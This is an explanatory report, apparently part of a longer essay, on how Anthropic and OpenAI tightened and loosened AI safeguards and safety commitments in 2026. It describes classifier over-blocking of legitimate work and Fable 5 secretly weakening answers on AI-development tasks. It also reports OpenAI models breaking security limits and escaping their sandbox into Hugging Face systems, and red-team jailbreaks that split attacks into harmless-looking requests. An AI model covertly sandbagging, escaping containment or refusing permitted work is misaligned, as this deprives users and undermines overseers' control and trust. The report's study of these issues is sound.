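Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different restrictions. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity blocks, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training a competing model on its answers. When a classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older, less capable model answers instead, which is called a *fallback*. At launch, the fallback model was always Claude Opus 4.8.

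Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was much better than a refusal, and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. But the fallbacks were spread very unevenly across users, so a biologist would have seen them constantly while someone drafting contracts might never have seen one.

The classifiers had to cover a wide range of requests because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where a company pays someone to break into its own systems. It allows many "low-risk" requests but blocks a large fraction of them, and it intends to allow benign requests such as debugging.

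Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones pass. These blocked requests make up much of what Anthropic calls the *safety margin*. The margin also helps against *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. A jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier will usually reach only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to do damage. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

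### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose users send 10 million requests about computer security and 1,000 of them are dangerous. The numbers here are invented, but any classifier that looks for something rare faces the same problem.

| Classifier | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 950 | 50 | 50,000 |
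| Wide margin | 990 | 10 | 300,000 |
| Wide margin, more accurate classifier | 990 | 10 | 50,000 |

With the narrow margin, the classifier blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests, but that is still about 53 harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one. With the wide margin, it blocks about 300 for each dangerous one. Harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even with a low error rate, the classifier blocks far more harmless requests than dangerous ones.

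Widening the margin catches 40 more dangerous requests and blocks 250,000 more harmless ones, or 6,250 for each extra dangerous request caught. If a fallback takes a dollar's worth of a user's time, the wider margin is justified only if stopping a dangerous request is worth more than $6,250. If one such request in 10,000 would lead to an attack costing $100 million, stopping one is worth $10,000 and the wider margin is justified. At one in 100,000, the value falls to $1,000, which is too low to justify it. Nobody knows the true rate, so reasonable people can disagree about the margin by a factor of ten or more.

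A company can cut false positives from 300,000 to 50,000 by building a more accurate classifier that misses no more dangerous requests than before, or by narrowing the margin and missing five times as many. Users would notice the same improvement either way.

### Limits that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers, without notifying the user, when it detected work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic disclosed this restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

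Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would obstruct people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the restriction visible.

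*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives. That may well be true, but researchers who received a weakened answer had no way of knowing it, so nobody could complain about the forgone benefit in a particular case. Anthropic kept the restriction but began sending these requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Willison would have preferred it to drop the whole category.

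### The export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

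Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the bypass gave attackers no new capabilities. But Anthropic had the most to lose of any company from the controls, and repeating the tasks from one report does not show what else the technique might have made possible.

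The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though the bypass it was trained to block had, if Anthropic is right, threatened nobody.

According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), from a software blog, some users insisted in July that Claude Fable 5 had become stupider, but they didn't know why. An outside benchmarking firm found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

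Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It gave no end date for these commitments. The government lifted the export controls after eighteen days but kept a larger role in deciding how Anthropic releases its models.

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to stagger the launch. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the request was reportedly prompted by a similar concern about cybersecurity. OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" towards wider access and said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

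The public had never had GPT-5.6, so the limit interrupted nobody's work, and the benefits people missed were harder to see than those lost by suspending Fable 5. The limit also had no obvious end point. Anthropic could show that it had fixed a specific bypass, whereas OpenAI was waiting for officials to be satisfied with a model in which nobody had publicly identified a comparable fault. Both companies asked for a repeatable process for future releases.

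### A scale for jailbreaks

The government had no agreed standard for judging how serious the Amazon report was. Anthropic responded with a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the draft's publication on 3 July.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

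- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A bypass is rated CJS-0 if its first score is zero, regardless of its other scores. According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker public models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0. Instead, the model was withdrawn worldwide. A shared scale might have prevented that, though a government is unlikely to accept a company's score for its own product.

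Assessors using the scale may also raise a rating above the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may never lower it. The first score, however, depends on what tools exist at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Few of the older restrictions in medicine or aviation had a comparable way for the assessed danger to fall over time without anyone having to argue for it.

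### Rewriting the biology classifier

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic abandoned that approach for Fable 5 partly because of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into patients in gene therapy. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. It beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for this task. Such a skill could speed up gene therapy or help someone design a dangerous virus.

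No incident prompted the biology restriction. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Compared with that delay, a biologist who got an answer from Opus lost nothing, and everyone else got the model sooner. But the comparison favours the restriction only while Anthropic keeps refining the classifier, and a company has less reason to hurry once it has launched.

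Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, describes how the work continued in this case. The company rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should block, spelling out harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

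Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom, and doctors could use it for more clinical work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that the safeguards still blocked work such as virology and toxicology. Those requests went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology requests.

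The size of a cut like this will vary between products because their users ask different things. Suppose the new classifier clears 95% of the everyday health questions that the old one blocked but only 10% of the research questions. If everyday questions made up 90% of the blocks in a chat app, its fallbacks would drop by about 87%. If they made up only 30% of the blocks in a laboratory tool, its fallbacks would drop by about 36%. The people with the most valuable uses for the model may therefore have gained least from the change, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

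### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying this figure was an average for Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions on biology, but this probably refers to the cut made in August, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the biology safeguards were the same as Fable 5's.

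Part of the cybersecurity reduction came from a policy change that let anyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocked searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable versions, because attackers are more likely to have only those. The classifier also made fewer mistakes on defensive work, such as repairing known flaws. At the same time, Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. A wider margin and a reduction can occur together only if the classifier has become more accurate or has less to block.

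According to the system card, Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, before the Amazon report and the stricter classifier that followed it. So within two months of adding that classifier, Anthropic had more than reversed the classifier's effect on harmless requests.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Multiplying the successive cuts puts cybersecurity blocks at about 16% of their level before Fable 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks at about 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6), but the cuts may not be comparable because Anthropic measured them on different groups of users. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration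 testing and most biology research.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Classifiers for cybersecurity and almost all biology, and hidden limits on AI development | Precaution |
| 10 June | Promise to make the limits on AI development visible | Complaints |
| 12 June | Suspension of both models | Reported bypass |
| 1 July | Return with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Reported bypass |
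| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Rewritten classifier |
| 1 September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code | Better classifier and looser policy |
| 9 November | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Further refinement |

The precautionary restrictions were much broader than the one that followed the bypass. Anthropic had said from the first day that it meant to narrow them, which probably made them easier to loosen. The company had already called the old level stricter than ideal, so nobody had to admit that it was a mistake.

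### Whether dangerous requests got through

At launch, Anthropic published some figures on how often the safeguards fail to block misuse. SC Media reports that the safeguards blocked every offensive task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. When an automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again after a block, it succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of those tasks were simple.

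Anthropic gave no miss rate for the August change, which did the most to loosen restrictions on biology. It said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Details of what the classifier misses would help an attacker, but a single percentage would reveal very little. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier became more accurate or merely more permissive, and a miss could do the most harm in biology.

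The evidence for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards is better. Its classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test set, and it resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. The first result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a test that a classifier passes perfectly cannot detect a small decline. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on known flaws. It never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Anthropic's policy allows such requests, so a stricter classifier for single requests would not necessarily have helped.

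Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. The safeguard tests cannot measure how many dangerous requests succeed in ordinary use. However, Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread across many requests and partly to identify false positives. An agency reviewing a drug or airport rule has no comparable record of what its restriction blocked.

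### What the blocks cost users

Complaints began on the first day. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions.

These users got a notice whenever a classifier blocked them and could take their business to a competitor, unlike the patients in Rochester who never heard of salbutamol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the changes to safeguards as a response to customers' feedback, alongside a lower price.

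Anthropic could also measure part of the loss directly, since Fable and Mythos are the same model. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. Paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with unrelated tasks. Economists estimating the losses from the 1962 drug law had no otherwise identical country without the law to compare with the United States.

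Academic researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks 250 of them, such as how to "kill" a computer process, along with 200 questions that a model should refuse. A model that refused everything would pass the second set but fail the first. OR-Bench, published by Justin Cui and colleagues in 2025, expanded the method to 80,000 questions by having a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones. It found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. FalseReject, a 2025 collection of 16,000 questions with suggested answers, found that training on them reduced needless refusals without making models much less safe.

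Such tests are normally run on a model by itself, so they would have missed most of Fable 5's false positives. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Fable 5.1 is the same model, and its blocks come from the classifiers around it. To measure these blocks, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

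Real conversations are a better test than invented questions, but the result depends on what counts as a false positive. The system card defines it as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. A penetration tester with a client's written permission is doing harmless work, but the classifier is meant to block that work, so the tester's lost time isn't counted as the result of a false positive.

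Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave and why, says that excessive caution is as real a risk as causing harm, and that failing to help usually has a downside even when it is justified. It warns Claude against citing unlikely harms or assuming bad intentions on thin evidence. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best response for the whole group. For most requests this favours helping, but the constitution accepts that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

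The wide margin on biology rests on that last argument. But the constitution guides Claude's own judgement, and a classifier can block a request that Claude would be willing to answer. The classifiers follow separate rules, which Anthropic also calls a constitution. A revision that added harmless uses to those rules unblocked most of the biology questions.

### Trusted access

A virologist and a would-be poisoner may send the same request, and a classifier has little information about who sent it. Beyond some point, improving the classifier cannot separate the two, so Anthropic has to find out who is asking. It offers versions of its models with looser safeguards through a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Anthropic recently expanded both programs, and organisations doing beneficial work in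 either field can apply for Mythos.

The biology programme addresses the main complaint that remained after the August change. It also resembles PreCheck, which let frequent flyers keep their shoes on and probably weakened the pressure to change the rule for everyone else. Pressure does not seem to have weakened in this way with Fable so far, since Anthropic kept reducing blocks for the general public while it expanded trusted access. But the remaining blocks affect professional research. Once the large laboratories have Mythos, the people still affected will mostly be students, amateurs and small organisations that find it harder to prove who they are.

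Anthropic has tried another approach for cybersecurity that avoids some of the checking. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. A user who receives only a security alert or a fix for a flaw can do much less damage. The company has therefore built Mythos into other firms' security tools. It also sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, to any business on its Enterprise plan, and the business doesn't have to join the Cyber Verification Program to use it.

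## AI companies' safety commitments that were loosened

Anthropic narrowed the blocks on Fable 5 largely because it had built a better classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI have also weakened written promises about how they would handle more dangerous future models, although nothing had shown that those models would be safer than the companies had feared.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if tests showed that a model had certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an *AI Safety Level* (ASL), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human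 help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety rules in its policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement about a British government proposal, calls this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

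The policy also let Anthropic lower a model from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if the dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. Information from other companies' models did not count. Anthropic reasoned that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable, and that counting such models could start a "race to the bottom".

### The third safety level

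Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic put under ASL-3, although the company had not established that the model needed it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force required the company to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. In this case, the threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

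Anthropic added classifiers that blocked a narrow class of weapons questions and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, so that a file as large as a model would take a long time to steal.

Anthropic said at the time that it "may remove or adjust" these protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but evidence for that conclusion was hard to get. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but that passing did not show the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ended, Anthropic had more powerful models. Anthropic could therefore impose ASL-3 because it was uncertain about the risk, but lifting it required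 evidence that usually arrived too late to matter, so the protections would probably have stayed even if Opus 4 had never needed them.

Eight days before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic loosened it by no longer requiring security against "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with continuing access to the systems that run its models. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak. That may be right, but Anthropic decided the requirement was unnecessary shortly before it would have had to meet it.

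### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic turned several of its strictest earlier commitments into recommendations for the industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | May 2025 version | Version 3.0 |
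|---|---|---|
| Security safeguards not ready in time | Pause training of equally or more capable models | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| ASL-3 protections | Required above the threshold | Kept, with a promise to "maintain or improve" them |
| Protection against theft by states | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the industry |
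| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic released a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its rivals and cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe. It also promises a delay if every rival with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which Anthropic says it expects.

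Anthropic's safety goals are "not hard commitments". Its new Risk Reports must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and they also cover some models that only its staff use. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions.

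Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, stress in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The ASL-3 protections behave like a ratchet, since Anthropic promised that they would never become less robust. The company loosened only requirements it had not yet had to meet.

Williams and Freund also note that version 3.0 no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old policy listed for further study. Less than four months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with strict cybersecurity blocks. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it is a poor guide to the restrictions users encounter.

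### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason for loosening its commitment was that it could not make the world safe by pausing on its own. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

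Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 3.9%, and it falls to about 3.0% if one company pauses. The pause does more harm than good only if it raises the risk from each of the other three by more than a third, for example because they lose the benefit of the pausing company's safety research. If the pausing company were half as dangerous as the others, an increase of about a sixth would be enough.

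A pause by a careful company does less good than a pause by a careless one. But Anthropic had promised to pause only when it could not make its models acceptably safe. In that situation it would be adding more to the total risk than usual, so the argument for continuing development is weakest in the cases the promise covered.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. No single company could provide some of the protections that more capable models might need, and the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that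 this would have defeated their purpose.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and though they disliked the new version at first, they came to think it better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. Their main concern was that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and that there will not be the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and defends going ahead.

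### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Some people complained that Anthropic had let them believe the pause was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had expected this complaint. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledged that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that the company could always revise the policy, and that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

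According to Williams and Freund, the exception in Anthropic's 2023 safety policy covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. From then on, if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

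Anyone who read that exception should have known that the promise was conditional. But it was in a footnote, while the first page of the May 2025 version still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The original policy had also rejected the idea that a rival's dangerous model could excuse Anthropic's own. Critics therefore have good grounds for saying that Anthropic went back on what it promised in 2023, even if it followed its own procedure for changing the policy.

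That procedure is quick and internal. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic does not have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. NIH, by contrast, had to publish a proposed change to its DNA guidelines at least 30 days before an open meeting.

### Four revisions in five months

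Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and some of the changes tightened it. In April, according to Anthropic (2026), it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company had already clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no commitment requires it, which is a much weaker promise than the original one.

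Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The others still get a version with few redactions. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive.

The company had the most trouble defining when AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. The definition matters because it determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when an outside review can become compulsory. In version 3.0, the threshold was the ability to fit two years of progress at the earlier rate into one year. If the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) to meet that threshold.

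Version 3.4 specifies that AI's contribution does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If progress would have fallen to a third of its old rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, progress is three times as fast as it would have been, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The distinction is sensible, but it means AI could be doing most of the work at Anthropic before the strictest reporting rules apply.

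### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

When OpenAI rewrote its framework, it removed persuasion, one of the four areas of risk tracked in the first version. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" on persuasion after safeguards. The new framework covers only risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify and left it to other rules, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It offered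 no evidence that its models had become less persuasive or that persuasion had become less harmful. Political manipulation may well be too gradual for this kind of test, but OpenAI gave up a limit on releasing models without adding an equivalent one.

The new framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

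OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which set no minimum level of safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If a rival released a model with almost none, OpenAI would need only slightly more. The main limit would then be OpenAI's own judgement that the change added little risk, which is easier to conclude once a rival has already made the world more dangerous.

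If a model reached the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026, the company described a separate document for complying with new laws and said the framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had still not made the planned update in August 2026, when it had to apply the Critical rule for the first time.

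### A pause and a restart

Before that, OpenAI had suspended a model that only its own staff could use. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model had sometimes broken security limits to finish a task. Existing tests had not revealed this problem, so OpenAI paused access.

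Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave staff a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows an entire task and can stop it, because steps that are acceptable individually can lead to an unacceptable result.

To check the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after the restart.

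OpenAI ran this test and judged the result itself, and its account mentions no outside reviewer. OpenAI did not give a pass mark or say how many situations it had recreated. If there had been only 20, the true rate of serious misses could have been as high as 14%, even if the monitor had missed no serious failure in the test. Restarting with limited staff access was cautious, since OpenAI could watch the model and suspend it again. But nobody outside the company could check whether it had restarted the model too soon or kept it suspended longer than necessary.

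In July, OpenAI said that models under test had broken out of their restricted environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. This was narrower than halting development, though the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that it judged adequate.

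OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown. The company had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It wanted better-isolated systems, broader monitoring and more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. This time OpenAI published its general conditions before the restart, but it didn't say how it would measure whether they had been met.

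The large run resumed on 28 August, ten days after that announcement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. One test tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. An older model, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra went on general release on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it might be Critical.

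### Why promises weakened while product rules tightened

OpenAI tightened its rules for teenagers and shelved adult mode after users had died. Nobody had died because Anthropic lacked protection against theft by states, and no family could accuse it of negligence for dropping a promise about models it had not built. If the weaker promises do lead to a disaster, the victims will be much easier to identify, but it will be too late for them to object. In most of the earlier cases, a restriction harmed people who could not know what they were losing, but here the people who cannot know are those a restriction would have protected.

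The company also bears the cost of a pause directly. Anthropic and OpenAI can estimate the sales they would lose, much as a bank can estimate the cost of a capital rule, and they don't need to lobby anyone to loosen the policy because they write it themselves. Anthropic's choices fit this explanation. It kept the ASL-3 protections, which it said it had been able to adopt "at reasonable costs", and dropped requirements that it expected to be very expensive or impossible to meet alone.

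Competition makes a pause more damaging to a company, because customers can move to a rival that has not paused. OpenAI added restrictions for teenagers despite competition, perhaps because these hurt its business less than a halt in training would and because it was already facing lawsuits. Competition can also lead one company to loosen its commitments after another does. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted policies like Anthropic's, and worry that some will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own without adding comparable reports.

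The Hugging Face break-in suggests that an incident can outweigh competition for a while. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. That may be true, since OpenAI had also just learned how capable Astra was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

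Anthropic did not join OpenAI's slowdown. A few days before OpenAI described the wider slowdown, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. He told Axios that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models behave as intended.

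## Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and other ways to revisit a rule

Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its promise to pause. A law is much harder to loosen because it normally stays in force until a legislature votes to repeal it. Governments have tried several ways to make themselves revisit old rules, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

### Laws that expire unless someone renews them

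Under a *sunset clause*, a rule expires on a set date unless the legislature or agency renews it. People who want to keep the rule therefore have to make the case for it.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Under these laws, a state agency or licensing board would close on a fixed date unless legislators voted to keep it. Several states later gave up the reviews, partly because they took a lot of time and closed few agencies. In Texas, which kept them, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most state agencies about every 12 years. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or moved the work of about 50 more.

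Occupational licensing has proved especially durable. In 2015 Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons looked for occupations that American states had stopped licensing and found eight cases in 40 years. Licensed workers turn up to defend a rule that keeps out competitors, while customers who might pay a little less without it do not turn up to oppose it. In such cases a sunset clause requires the rule's supporters to justify keeping it, which they can easily do.

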